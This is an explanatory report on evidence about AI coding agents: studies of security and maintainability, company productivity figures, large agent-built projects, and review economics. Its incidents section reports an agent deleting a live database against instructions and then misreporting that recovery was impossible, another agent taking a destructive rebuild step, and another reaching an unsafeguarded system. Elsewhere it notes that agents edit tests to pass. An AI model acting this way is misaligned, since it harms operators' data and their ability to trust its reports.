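None of these studies assigned tasks at random, so agents may have had easier or harder work than people. People may also check a new agent's work more suspiciously and so find more of its faults. The agents are also old, since the pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared all date from before July 2025. On balance, agents' code from 2025 probably needed somewhat more bug fixing than human code in the same projects, but it is unknown how far this applies to the models of late 2026.

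### Security holes in code that works

Security tests are more up to date. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and asked six 2026 models to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. The models had three tasks for each vulnerability: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the program. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack succeeded.

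Five of the six models produced working code on about 90% of the tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and was secure on 25.1% of them. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, which makes one of the models tested, but that model ranked in the middle.

Every task in the study comes from a place where the original developers had made a mistake, so their code would score zero. The researchers also favoured the harder cases. The result therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of AI-written code is insecure. A fair comparison would give the same descriptions to developers who had never seen the code, which the study didn't do.

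Models did best on memory safety, such as checking that a program doesn't read past the end of a list, and wrote working, secure code in 34.3% of those attempts. A careful programmer includes such checks without being asked. The rate was 18.3% for access control, which would include checking who may open the shop's download link, and 0.7% where the danger was exposing private information. Code alone doesn't show which information is private, so somebody has to state it.

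Wu and colleagues also ran four of the models again with one extra sentence asking for secure code.

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the models, that is a large gain from a sentence anyone can write, but the sentence hardly helped with private information. The shop's owner would probably do better to ask specifically that the shop refuse requests for another customer's file, although the researchers didn't test such instructions.

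The gap is smaller in real projects, where agents' code can be compared with people's. Xia and Miller ran automatic scanners on every commit and found that, per line of source code, agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings as people's, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. A warning may not be a real flaw, and scanners that look for known patterns would probably miss the shop's leaking link, because the code contains nothing unusual apart from the missing check.

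### Code that becomes harder to change

Researchers often measure upkeep by comparing whole projects before and after they adopt an AI tool. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted the code editor Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that didn't. The adopters added three to five times as much code as expected in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months.

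There were also lasting increases in warnings from an automatic code checker, which rose by 30%, and in complexity, which rose by 42%. The complexity score goes up with branches and loops, which make code hard to follow. Much of the rise came from the projects getting bigger. After the researchers accounted for size, complexity was still 9% higher than in similar projects, but the difference in warnings disappeared. Projects that became more complex added less code later, which may help explain why the early gain in speed faded.

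Most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when many people used it as an editor with AI help. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) used nearly the same method in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* to study agents that submit whole pull requests. They separated projects where the agent was the first visible AI tool from those that had already used an editor with AI help.

| Change after adopting an agent | Agent was the first AI tool | AI editor came first |
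|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +4% |
| Lines added | +77% | +1% |
| Code-checker warnings | +18% | +17% |
| Complexity | +35% | +35% |

The second column shows 35% more complexity and almost no extra output, but the agent can't have caused all of that complexity, because it was already unusually high two months before those projects adopted one. The group was also small, with 167 projects and only 92 for comparison, and its increase in warnings could be due to chance. The first column is more reliable and resembles the Cursor result.

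In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) counted individual problems instead of project totals and found 484,366 in 302,600 AI-written commits. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, patterns that work but make code harder to maintain. Of the problems they could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project, though a problem also counted as gone if somebody had deleted the whole file. It's impossible to say whether 22.7% is high without the same figure for human commits.

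Measures like these are only indirect evidence of how long the next change will take, which is what a team wants to know. Borg and colleagues tested that directly in a randomised trial and found no clear difference, but professionals had shaped the code.

### Breaking other people's code

A code change can work as intended and still break other programs that depend on the changed code. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, searched Python projects for edits that could do this, such as removing a function or changing the inputs it requires. Of the files that agents edited, 3.45% had at least one such edit, compared with 7.40% of the files that people edited. The type of work made a large difference to these rates.

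| Type of change | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Making code faster | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores, such as routine upkeep | 9.35% | 4.95% |

This may be partly because agents tend to add code where people would edit existing code. Popescu and colleagues found that additions made up a larger share of agents' changes than of people's. Adding a new function rarely breaks anything. Agents did worse than people at refactoring and chores, which require changing existing code.

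The researchers counted potential breaks, including deleted functions that nobody used. They also looked only at the code itself. If an agent renames a function in the shop's code, the shop's tests will probably catch any place there that still uses the old name, but they won't catch it in the warehouse script, which is stored somewhere else. An operator who doesn't know the script exists won't catch it either.

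### How a codebase decays while every test passes

The habit of adding code has a cost that appears later. Suppose the shop already has a function that decides whether an order counts as cancelled, and an agent building the export writes its own:

```python
# account.py, already in the shop's code
def is_cancelled(order):
    return order.status == "cancelled"

# export.py, added by an agent
def was_cancelled(order):
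    return order.status == "cancelled"
```

The export works and its tests pass. A year later, the shop adds a "refused" status for parcels that customers send back unopened. The shop wants to treat these as cancelled, so an agent updates `is_cancelled` and adds a test. Every test passes, including the ones for the export, because none of them exports a refused parcel. The spreadsheet now lists refused parcels as ordinary purchases, and business customers copy them into their tax returns.

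Both changes worked as intended. A reviewer of the second would see only the edit to `account.py`, with no hint that a copy exists elsewhere. After fifty such changes, the tests will still pass, but adding a simple rule may require searching the entire codebase.

People write duplicates too, and it isn't clear that agents have made them more common. The share of duplicated lines rose by 7% in the Cursor projects, which could be chance, and Agarwal and colleagues found small changes in both directions. But tools that measure duplication generally detect only longer matching passages, so they would miss a copy as short as this one.

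There is better evidence that agents copy security weaknesses. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents each task twice in real C and C++ projects, changing only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe or unsafe. When that code was unsafe, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the problem affects newer agents too. The test covered only 20 pairs of tasks, all chosen because similar code existed to copy. In a second test, where agents built separate web applications next to insecure ones, the drop was only 3.4 points.

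Warning the agents to be careful with existing code reduced the copying of its flaws but didn't stop it. If one of the shop's older pages doesn't check who is logged in, an agent may well build the export without that check too. Fixing that page first would also protect later work.

### Repairs and tests by agents

Agents also fix faults. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 pull requests in which agents tried to fix something, and projects merged 65.0% of them, or roughly 5,300 fixes. Some of those bugs might otherwise have gone unfixed for years, though the total doesn't show how many were old and how many came from agents.

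Agents do much of the repair work on their own code. Of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues verified, the agent that wrote the code opened 69.6% and people opened 27.4%. A person may still have noticed the fault and asked for the repair in the cases where the agent opened the fix. In one example from Liu and colleagues, Copilot introduced a flaw that let attackers run their own commands on a server, and a later commit made with Copilot's help removed it.

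Sun and colleagues found that simply asking agents to review their own code can catch more of these faults. When agents reviewed insecure code they had just written, they identified the weakness in 69.9% of cases. They often had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it while writing. The researchers asked only about code that was insecure, so the figure doesn't show how many false alarms an operator would have to sort through.

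There is less evidence on tests. Popescu and colleagues cite a study of 567 Claude Code pull requests, which often added tests, updated documentation or tidied existing code. Extra tests can protect a project for years if they check the right things. A test for refused parcels in the export would have caught the faulty spreadsheet if someone had thought to write it.

### When nobody knows the code

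A developer who wrote `was_cancelled` by hand might have remembered it a year later, but if an agent wrote it, perhaps nobody ever knew it was there. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research in which developers felt less ownership of code as agents worked more independently, and an older study of Windows in which components with many occasional contributors failed more often. An agent that starts each task with no memory of the last one is like an occasional contributor, although it can read the whole codebase far faster than a newcomer.

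People still do much of the later work on code that agents wrote. In one study that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues describe, people made 83.2% of the commits to a sample of 508 agent-generated files. Those commits include every kind of change, so agents could still have opened most of the fixes. Agents may also have written some of the commits under people's names.

Projects that skip code review seem to have more trouble. Xia and Miller found that agents' code changed about 6% faster, relative to human code in the same project, for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review. Review may catch bad code early, and it means at least one other person has read the change. But careful projects differ from careless ones in many ways, and the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

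None of these studies tested whether a team still understood its software after a year of working with agents. There is only indirect evidence. Engineers who learned a library with AI scored lower on a quiz about it, and human reviewers asked fewer questions about AI-written code than about their colleagues' code. The shop would notice lost understanding when the wholesale customer's export slowed down the checkout at noon and nobody on duty knew where to look. An agent could probably find the slow query, but someone would still have to decide whether its fix was safe to release while customers were paying.

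## Case reports from companies and from large projects built by agents

The companies that make coding agents also use them heavily, and several publish figures about their own programming. These reports are more recent than most research, and a single success is enough to show that agents can do a task. But the reports are poor evidence of how often agents succeed, because a company chooses which projects to write about and usually sells the tool it describes.

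### Shares of AI-written code

Google has reported the share of its new code generated by AI three times. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives the figures as 25% in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. The Deep Dive's *75% Of Google’s New Code Now AI-Generated* attributes the last figure to chief executive Sundar Pichai's remarks at the Cloud Next conference and adds that engineers approve the code. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* gives figures for Microsoft and Meta, but these measure different things.

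| Company | Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | 25% | New code that AI generated |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | New code that AI generated |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generated |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | 20–30% | AI-written code in some projects |
| Meta | Late 2025 | 55% | Target for agent-assisted changes in certain groups |
| Google DeepMind | October 2026 | About 88% | Code changes that needed a person to steer or contribute |
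| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Code merged per contributor per day, compared with 2021–2024 |

Google's first figure predates practical agents, so developers must have accepted most of that code from autocomplete, a few lines at a time. By April 2026 agents were writing whole changes. An engineer who approves an agent's 400-line export has far more to understand at once than one who accepts a suggested line, although both would count as approving AI-generated code.

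Google also requires approval for code that people write, so "approved by engineers" describes its normal procedure. An engineer may have corrected the agent ten times before approving the code, or may have only glanced at it. The Decoder also reports that agents and developers together finished a complex migration six times faster than a year earlier. A migration moves a program to a new system or programming language, usually without changing what it does. This suits agents because the new program can be checked against the old one.

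Meta's 55% was a goal, and the company may have missed it. Such a goal could also change how developers use agents. If the shop's owner told the developer to use an agent for at least 55% of changes, the developer could comply by having the agent fix typos.

### The changes that still needed a person

Google DeepMind has published a figure that bears much more directly on how much work is left for operators. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

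The two parts of that statement are compatible because one counts code and the other counts changes. Suppose a team merges 100 changes of 50 lines each. In 88 of them an engineer rewrites five lines, and in the other 12 the agent does everything. AI has written 91% of the lines, but people have contributed to 88% of the changes. The second figure would still be 88% if engineers had rewritten half of each of those 88 changes, or had only typed a short correction to the agent, so it measures how often people were involved but not how many hours they spent.

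About 12% of changes needed neither steering nor a human contribution, though somebody may still have chosen the task and approved the result.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the same month, assesses the laboratory's own research. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it reports that AI is automating some components of that work while people remain involved. The assessment belongs to a chapter on the risk of losing control of AI, where human involvement is reassuring, though a report on productivity would count it as a cost.

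About seven weeks later, the laboratory's chief gave a different impression. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements could be true if research is becoming harder and AI's help mainly keeps progress at its usual pace. The laboratory also has reasons to describe the same facts differently in a safety report and in an interview about how fast it releases products. The formal finding is the better guide to how much people still do because it addresses that question directly.

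### Anthropic's eightfold rise

Kwa estimated that agents have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Kwa based this estimate on the eightfold rise in merged code per contributor, a count that has its own weaknesses.

A contributor is anyone who has written merged code in the past twelve months. If sales staff start writing small scripts with Claude, they count as contributors and probably lower the average. If people who rarely programmed stop altogether, the average rises. Kwa thinks neither effect is likely to be large.

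Longer code is a more serious problem. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code has become longer by that factor, the eightfold rise in output per person shrinks to about 4.4 times. However, output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that rise, so a switch from human code to longer AI code can't explain most of it.

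Some of the extra code may also be for things nobody would have built by hand, like the shop's interactive sales chart. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a map of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and a complete rewrite of a project's statistics to check a single result.

Even a researcher who gets 2.5 times as much done doesn't make the laboratory progress 2.5 times as fast, because AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

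$$R = U^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

*R* is the factor by which research speeds up, *U* is the factor by which the researchers' work increases, and *C* is the factor by which their computing power increases. If computing power stays the same (*C* = 1), researchers who do 2.5 times as much work make progress about 1.66 times as fast. To double the pace, they would have to do about 3.5 times as much work.

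This helps explain why Anthropic reported so much more code but wrote in April 2026 that AI had come nowhere near doubling its overall pace of progress. The company added that AI had mostly sped up carrying out engineering work rather than judging what research to do. Its session records show a similar division between planning and execution.

Anthropic's staff estimated much higher gains for themselves, with the median respondent to a March 2026 survey reporting a fourfold rise in output. Surveys like this are hard to interpret. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and concluded that the staff survey cited there provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and said that, in its experience, people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

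### What METR found inside Anthropic

An outside evaluator with access to internal data can avoid some of these problems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports one such evaluation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

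METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes the company as developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before. That claim is broader than METR's finding, which concerns well-specified tasks.

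METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Kwa's estimate implies a similar figure, 1.66, but the two figures use different starting dates and both come from people at METR, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is more confident about what didn't cause the acceleration, and that it rules out faster growth in the computing power used for training.

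The assessment adds good evidence that AI speeds up a software-heavy organisation as a whole, which counts of lines of code could not show. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within a year, but at the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, code review held back finished work. One possible reason is that much research code has to work only for the researcher who runs it, while a customer's software has to pass all of the firm's checks. However, METR mainly measured the models, not how often people intervened to improve them, and progress could double even if a person steered every change.

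Readers also can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to disclose this and to publish its main conclusions.

The same access let METR partly disagree with Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outside reviewers may well disagree with a company about how much its AI can do unaided, even when they see the same data.

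### Four projects built mostly by agents

In OpenAI's internal records, agents finished fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Yet *Harness engineering* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how one of the company's teams built an entire product without writing any code by hand. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Anthropic researcher Carlini describes having agents write a program that translates C code into processor instructions.

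In the other two projects, agents formalised mathematical proofs, which means they wrote them in a language that a computer can check line by line. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) covers a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) covers the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof of the classification runs to about 15,000 pages.

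| Project | Who set the goal | What checked the work | What people did along the way | What was wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, two weeks | One researcher | Existing test suites, scripts and an older compiler | Improved the checks when agents went astray | Slow output, missing parts, repairs that broke other features |
| OpenAI's product, five months | Three engineers, later seven | Tests and style rules, which agents wrote to the engineers' design | Set tasks and judged results, with code review optional | Uneven code that needed regular tidying |
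| Fermat's Last Theorem, 11 days | One researcher | A proof checker | One researcher supervised dozens of agents | No gap in the logic |
| Finite simple groups, 24 days | Axiom Math's staff | A proof checker | Staff directed dozens of agents | No gap in the logic |

#### A compiler that had to build Linux

Carlini ran sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 at once. Each copy worked in its own container, a sealed-off environment, and a simple loop started a new session whenever the last one ended. To avoid duplicating work, each agent claimed a task by writing a small file, then released the claim after merging its work. No agent was in charge of the others. After nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 in fees, they had written 100,000 lines of code.

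Carlini put most of his own effort into the environment the agents worked in. He collected test suites, wrote scripts that tried the compiler on real programs, and watched for mistakes that showed where new tests were needed. He warns that an agent will work towards passing whatever tests it is given, so a faulty test leads it to solve the wrong problem. He made some changes to accommodate the agents' weaknesses. For example, long test output filled up their working memory, so he had the scripts print a few lines and save the rest to a file.

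The plan broke down when the agents tried to compile Linux, the core of an operating system. The test suites had many small programs, so each agent could work on a different failure. Compiling Linux was a single huge task, so every agent ran into the same fault, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler already known to build Linux correctly. A script compiled most of the files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting system worked, the selected files were probably fine. If it failed, the fault was somewhere in the selection, and the script could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow it down. If one of 1,000 selected files caused the failure, halving the group each time would find it in about ten steps. Different agents could now look for different faults in different files.

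The project needed a great deal of human skill, though very little human programming. He did not write the compiler's code, but he recognised why sixteen agents were getting in each other's way and knew that GCC could separate their work. Someone with no knowledge of compilers would have been unlikely to think of that.

The finished compiler could build Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most suites. It still relied on GCC for an early step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a runnable program, were not reliable. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimizations turned off. Carlini judged the compiler's own code reasonable but well below an expert's. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked, and he could not get the agents to overcome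 several of the limits. The model dates from February 2026, so stronger ones may do better.

#### A product with no hand-written code

OpenAI's team started with an empty repository in August 2025. Five months later, the repository had about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests opened by agents, or about 3.5 a day per engineer. The product had daily users inside OpenAI and some testers outside, so the code had to keep working. The team estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but nobody built the same product by hand for comparison.

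The engineers described tasks, and Codex wrote everything else, including tests, documentation and the setup of automated checks. Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and information. When an agent failed, the engineers asked what it was missing and had Codex add it. They let agents open the application in a browser, take screenshots, and search its logs, so they could reproduce faults and confirm their fixes worked. A single run could last six hours.

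Agents also reviewed most of the code. People could read a pull request but didn't have to. To keep the program well structured, the engineers set strict rules about which parts could depend on which others, and automated checks enforced them. For the shop, such a rule might require the export to use the existing order history instead of reading the database directly. A check could then stop an agent from bypassing the function that decides who may see an order.

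The agents copied whatever patterns they found in the code, including bad ones. For a while, the team spent every Friday cleaning up. It then wrote its preferences down as rules and had agents search for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person could review in under a minute. The engineers still set the standard, but they had to state each preference only once. OpenAI says it doesn't know how well the code's structure will hold up over years.

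#### Two proofs that a computer could check

A proof checker is much stricter than a test suite. The shop's tests try the export with a few customers, while a checker confirms that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps. If the agents leave a gap, the checker rejects the proof, and they can try again without anyone reading the failed attempt.

A person still has to make sure that the computer has checked the right statement. In Lean, a widely used language for such proofs, Fermat's Last Theorem can look like this:

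```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In words, if *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number above 2, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. A mathematician can read this statement in a minute. The proof may be enormous, but the reader only needs to confirm that it rests on accepted assumptions. If an agent had written `2 < n` as `20 < n`, the checker would have accepted a proof of a weaker theorem.

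The classification of finite simple groups takes more reading because its statement refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, each of which needs a correct definition. Axiom Math's staff therefore had to check more than a single line, though far less than 15,000 pages. The work also exposed errors in the published human arguments, most of them minor, which shows how much more thorough the checker is than ordinary reading.

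#### Why a machine could check the work

All four projects gave agents an automated check they could run as often as needed, which is why so few people could direct so much work. If a person had needed to judge every attempt, sixteen agents would have spent most of their time waiting.

The projects differ in how much their checks covered, and most of the remaining faults are in things the checks didn't cover. The proof checkers covered the whole proof. The compiler's tests covered whether compiled programs gave the right answers, but hardly covered how fast those programs ran or how readable the compiler's own code was, and the compiler was weak in both. At OpenAI, people had to notice bad structure before they could write a rule against it.

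These goals were also unusually suitable because decades of work on compilers had produced the tests and GCC, and mathematicians already knew that both theorems were true. The shop has no older export to compare with and no test suite for what its customers want. The owner can supply a total from the books, which lets a machine check one part of the export. A proof could check more of what ordinary software does, if someone stated precisely what the program must do.

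Some demonstrations omit details that an operator would need. Latent Space reports Google's claim that 93 agents built a working operating system in 12 hours, using more than 15,000 requests to a Gemini model. "Working" could mean that the system starts and opens a window, or that it can safely run a business, and the two would need very different checks. Without knowing which checks the system had to pass, readers can tell little about the quality of the agents' work.

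### When agents damage working systems

Companies write less often about failures. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) is a useful exception from a Google Cloud team that works with agents every day.

The team's problems began with a pull request too large for any one reviewer to understand. They tried to split it, but the first piece couldn't be merged without the second, or the second without the third, which was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. Meanwhile, other developers were changing the same files. By the end of the week, the main codebase was broken and nobody could test the product as a whole. In another common problem, an agent worked from a day-old copy of a file and called a function that a colleague had since renamed.

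The team responded by requiring tests, which AI writes, and automatic checks of the code's form. Reviewers stopped arguing about style in code that the team would soon throw away and paid more attention to the overall design. They could also approve a change on condition that its tests passed, instead of waiting twelve hours for a colleague to wake up. Each pull request now comes with an AI-written summary of what it changes and what it might break. Boonstra doesn't report whether the number of faults has fallen since.

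In a separate incident, Boonstra asked an agent to create a button that would start another agent, which sent emails. Boonstra let the first agent act without approval. It made the button, then opened the application in a browser and clicked the button. Nobody had given a web address for the email agent, so the first agent connected to an old version without safeguards, and fifty colleagues received emails with invented content.

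Reading the code for the button would probably not have prevented this. The agent did the damage while testing its work, using an address and an old system it should not have been able to reach. The team then made agents get permission from an automatic policy check before using any tool, replaced real names and addresses in templates with placeholders, and removed the old agents. The shop's equivalent would be to test the export on invented customers, with no access to the service that emails real ones.

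Two better-known failures follow the same pattern. In July 2025, an agent from the app-building company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no further changes. The agent wrongly said that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating development databases from those used by customers. It also announced a mode in which people could plan with the agent without letting it change the code.

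The Financial Times reported in February 2026 on a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make a change, and it chose to delete and rebuild part of a system. A service that customers use to track their spending was down for 13 hours in one region of China. Amazon denied that AI was the cause and blamed an engineer's permissions, which were broader than they should have been. The two accounts are compatible, because the agent chose a destructive step and the permissions allowed it. Amazon then required a second person to review access to live systems.

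In these three cases, the agent's actions were easy to identify because the damage followed within minutes. Faults in code are harder to trace. If a customer discovers the shop's leaking download link months later, somebody has to find the lines responsible and work out whether an agent wrote them. Even if an agent did, that may reveal little about whether AI makes more mistakes than people. At a company where AI writes 75% of new code, about three-quarters of new faults would be in AI-written code even if agents and people made the same number of mistakes per line.

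## How acceptance criteria for AI-written code are set

Teams set acceptance criteria, the conditions a change must meet before anyone merges or releases it, because tracing a fault after it has harmed a customer is slow and expensive. Checking each criterion takes time or money, so a team also has to decide how many checks are worth making for a given change.

### Seven checks, from cheap to expensive

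| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Who needs skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program builds | Typing errors, missing files | Anything that runs but does the wrong thing | A developer, once, to set it up |
| Tests pass | Broken behaviour that somebody thought to test | Cases nobody thought of, such as a second customer | Whoever decides what to test |
| Scans are clean | Known weak patterns, outdated libraries, passwords left in the code | Missing checks, wrong business rules | Someone who can tell a real warning from a false one |
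| An AI reviewer agrees | Many faults that are visible in the code | Wishes nobody wrote down, mistakes it shares with the agent | Someone who can sort its comments |
| A person reviews it | Conflicts with unwritten plans, poor structure | Whatever the reviewer is too tired or too new to notice | A programmer who knows the codebase |
| A few users get it first | Slowness and crashes with real data | Rare faults, and faults nobody notices | Someone who can run a live system |
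| It is proved correct | Every violation of a stated property | Anything outside that statement | Someone who can state the property exactly |

Once a developer has set up builds, tests and scans, a computer can run them on every change with little further effort, while human reviewers have to apply their skill again each time. The shop's owner could ask an agent to set up these automated checks, but then the agent would also decide what to test.

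A canary release, which gives a change to a few users first, works well for faults that are common and easy to see. If the export fails for one customer in 1,000 and 50 customers try it, the chance that any of them sees the failure is only about 5%. A small trial also limits most damage to the people in it. The leaking download link is an exception, because any of those 50 customers could open everyone else's orders.

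### Tests from the agent that wrote the code

Suppose the shop keeps a $40 fee when a customer cancels late, and records it as the price of the cancelled order. Nobody tells the agent, which assumes that cancelled orders cost nothing. It writes this function and a test for it:

```python
def export_total(orders):
    return sum(o.price for o in orders if o.status != "cancelled")

def test_export_total():
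    orders = [Order(price=100, status="paid"),
              Order(price=40, status="cancelled")]
    assert export_total(orders) == 100
```

The test passes, but the shop's books show $140, because the code and the test share the same wrong assumption.

Passing tests is weaker evidence that code is sound when the agent wrote the tests itself. In a hypothetical set of 100 changes, 8 are faulty and every sound change passes its tests. If independent tests catch 60% of the faults, 3.2 faulty changes remain among the 95.2 that pass, so the risk that a passing change is faulty falls from 8% to 3.4%. If the agent's own tests catch only 20%, 6.4 remain among 98.4, and the risk falls only to 6.5%.

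Osmani warns that an agent may change how a program behaves and then edit existing tests to match. Osmani advises reviewers to read changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code.

Teams can make such tests more informative by running each new test on the old code, where it should fail. They can also break the code on purpose, for example by replacing `!=` with `==`, and see whether any test fails. This is called mutation testing, and it exposes tests that check almost nothing, but it wouldn't help here. The test above would fail on the altered code but still require the wrong total. Only an expected answer from another source, such as the books, reveals the mistake. A second agent that sees the request but not the code would be more independent, though it might make the same guess about cancelled orders.

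Tests written by the agent are still worth keeping, because they show when a later change alters what the program does.

### How the standard follows from the damage

Osmani sets the depth of review by what happens when the code breaks, how long it will stay in use, and how many people have to understand it. Under this approach, a change to a setting gets an automatic style check and a glance, while a change to a payment system gets tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person responsible for that system.

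| Software | What a fault could do | Can anyone undo it? | A reasonable standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A throwaway script that renames copies of 300 product photos | Give some photos the wrong name | Yes, by running it again | The result looks right |
| An internal list of refused parcels | Waste a colleague's afternoon | Usually, by hand | Tests, an AI reviewer and no access to anything it doesn't need |
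| The shop's payment system | Charge thousands of customers twice, or expose card details | Refunds are possible, but nobody can recall stolen details | Every automated check, a human reviewer who knows the system, and a gradual release |
| A pump that doses a drug | Kill a patient | No | Written requirements, a test for each, independent checking and a regulator's approval |

What a program can access matters more than its intended use. A throwaway script that runs on the shop's live database therefore belongs near the bottom of this table. The standard should also rise when a prototype gains users, but Osmani thinks teams often keep their old habits for a few months too long.

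### When a human reader pays for itself

For software between the extremes, a team can estimate whether human review is worth the time it takes. For example, a team might make 100 changes a week, of which 8 are faulty. Tests catch 60% of the faults, leaving 3.2. An AI reviewer catches half of those, leaving 1.6. A person then spends 30 minutes reviewing each change and catches half of the remaining faults, or 0.8 a week.

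That reading takes 50 hours. At $100 an hour it costs $5,000, or $6,250 for each fault it stops, so it pays only if a fault that reaches users costs more than $6,250 on average. In general, the break-even cost *D* is:

$$D = \frac{t \times w}{p \times m \times c}$$

Here *t* is the reading time per change, *w* the hourly wage, *p* the share of changes that are faulty, *m* the share of faults that get past the earlier checks, and *c* the share of those that the person catches. With the numbers above, *D* is (0.5 × 100) ÷ (0.08 × 0.2 × 0.5), or $6,250.

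As coding agents and AI reviewers improve, a person stops fewer faults per hour of reading. Without the AI reviewer, the person would stop 1.6 faults in the same 50 hours, and the break-even cost would be $3,125. If agents improved until only 2 changes in 100 were faulty, the break-even cost would rise to $25,000.

A team also has to use the average cost of a fault, which may depend almost entirely on rare, expensive faults. Suppose nine out of ten faults that reach the reviewer would cost $200 each and the tenth would leak customer data and cost $100,000. The average is $10,180, so reading all the code saves money even though most of the faults it stops are trivial.

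Reading only the riskiest changes usually costs less per fault stopped than reading all of them. Suppose 20 of the 100 changes touch logins, payments or customer data, and contain 1.2 of the 1.6 remaining faults. Reading those 20 takes 10 hours and stops 0.6 faults, at $1,667 per fault. Reading the other 80 takes 40 hours and stops 0.2 faults, at $20,000 per fault.

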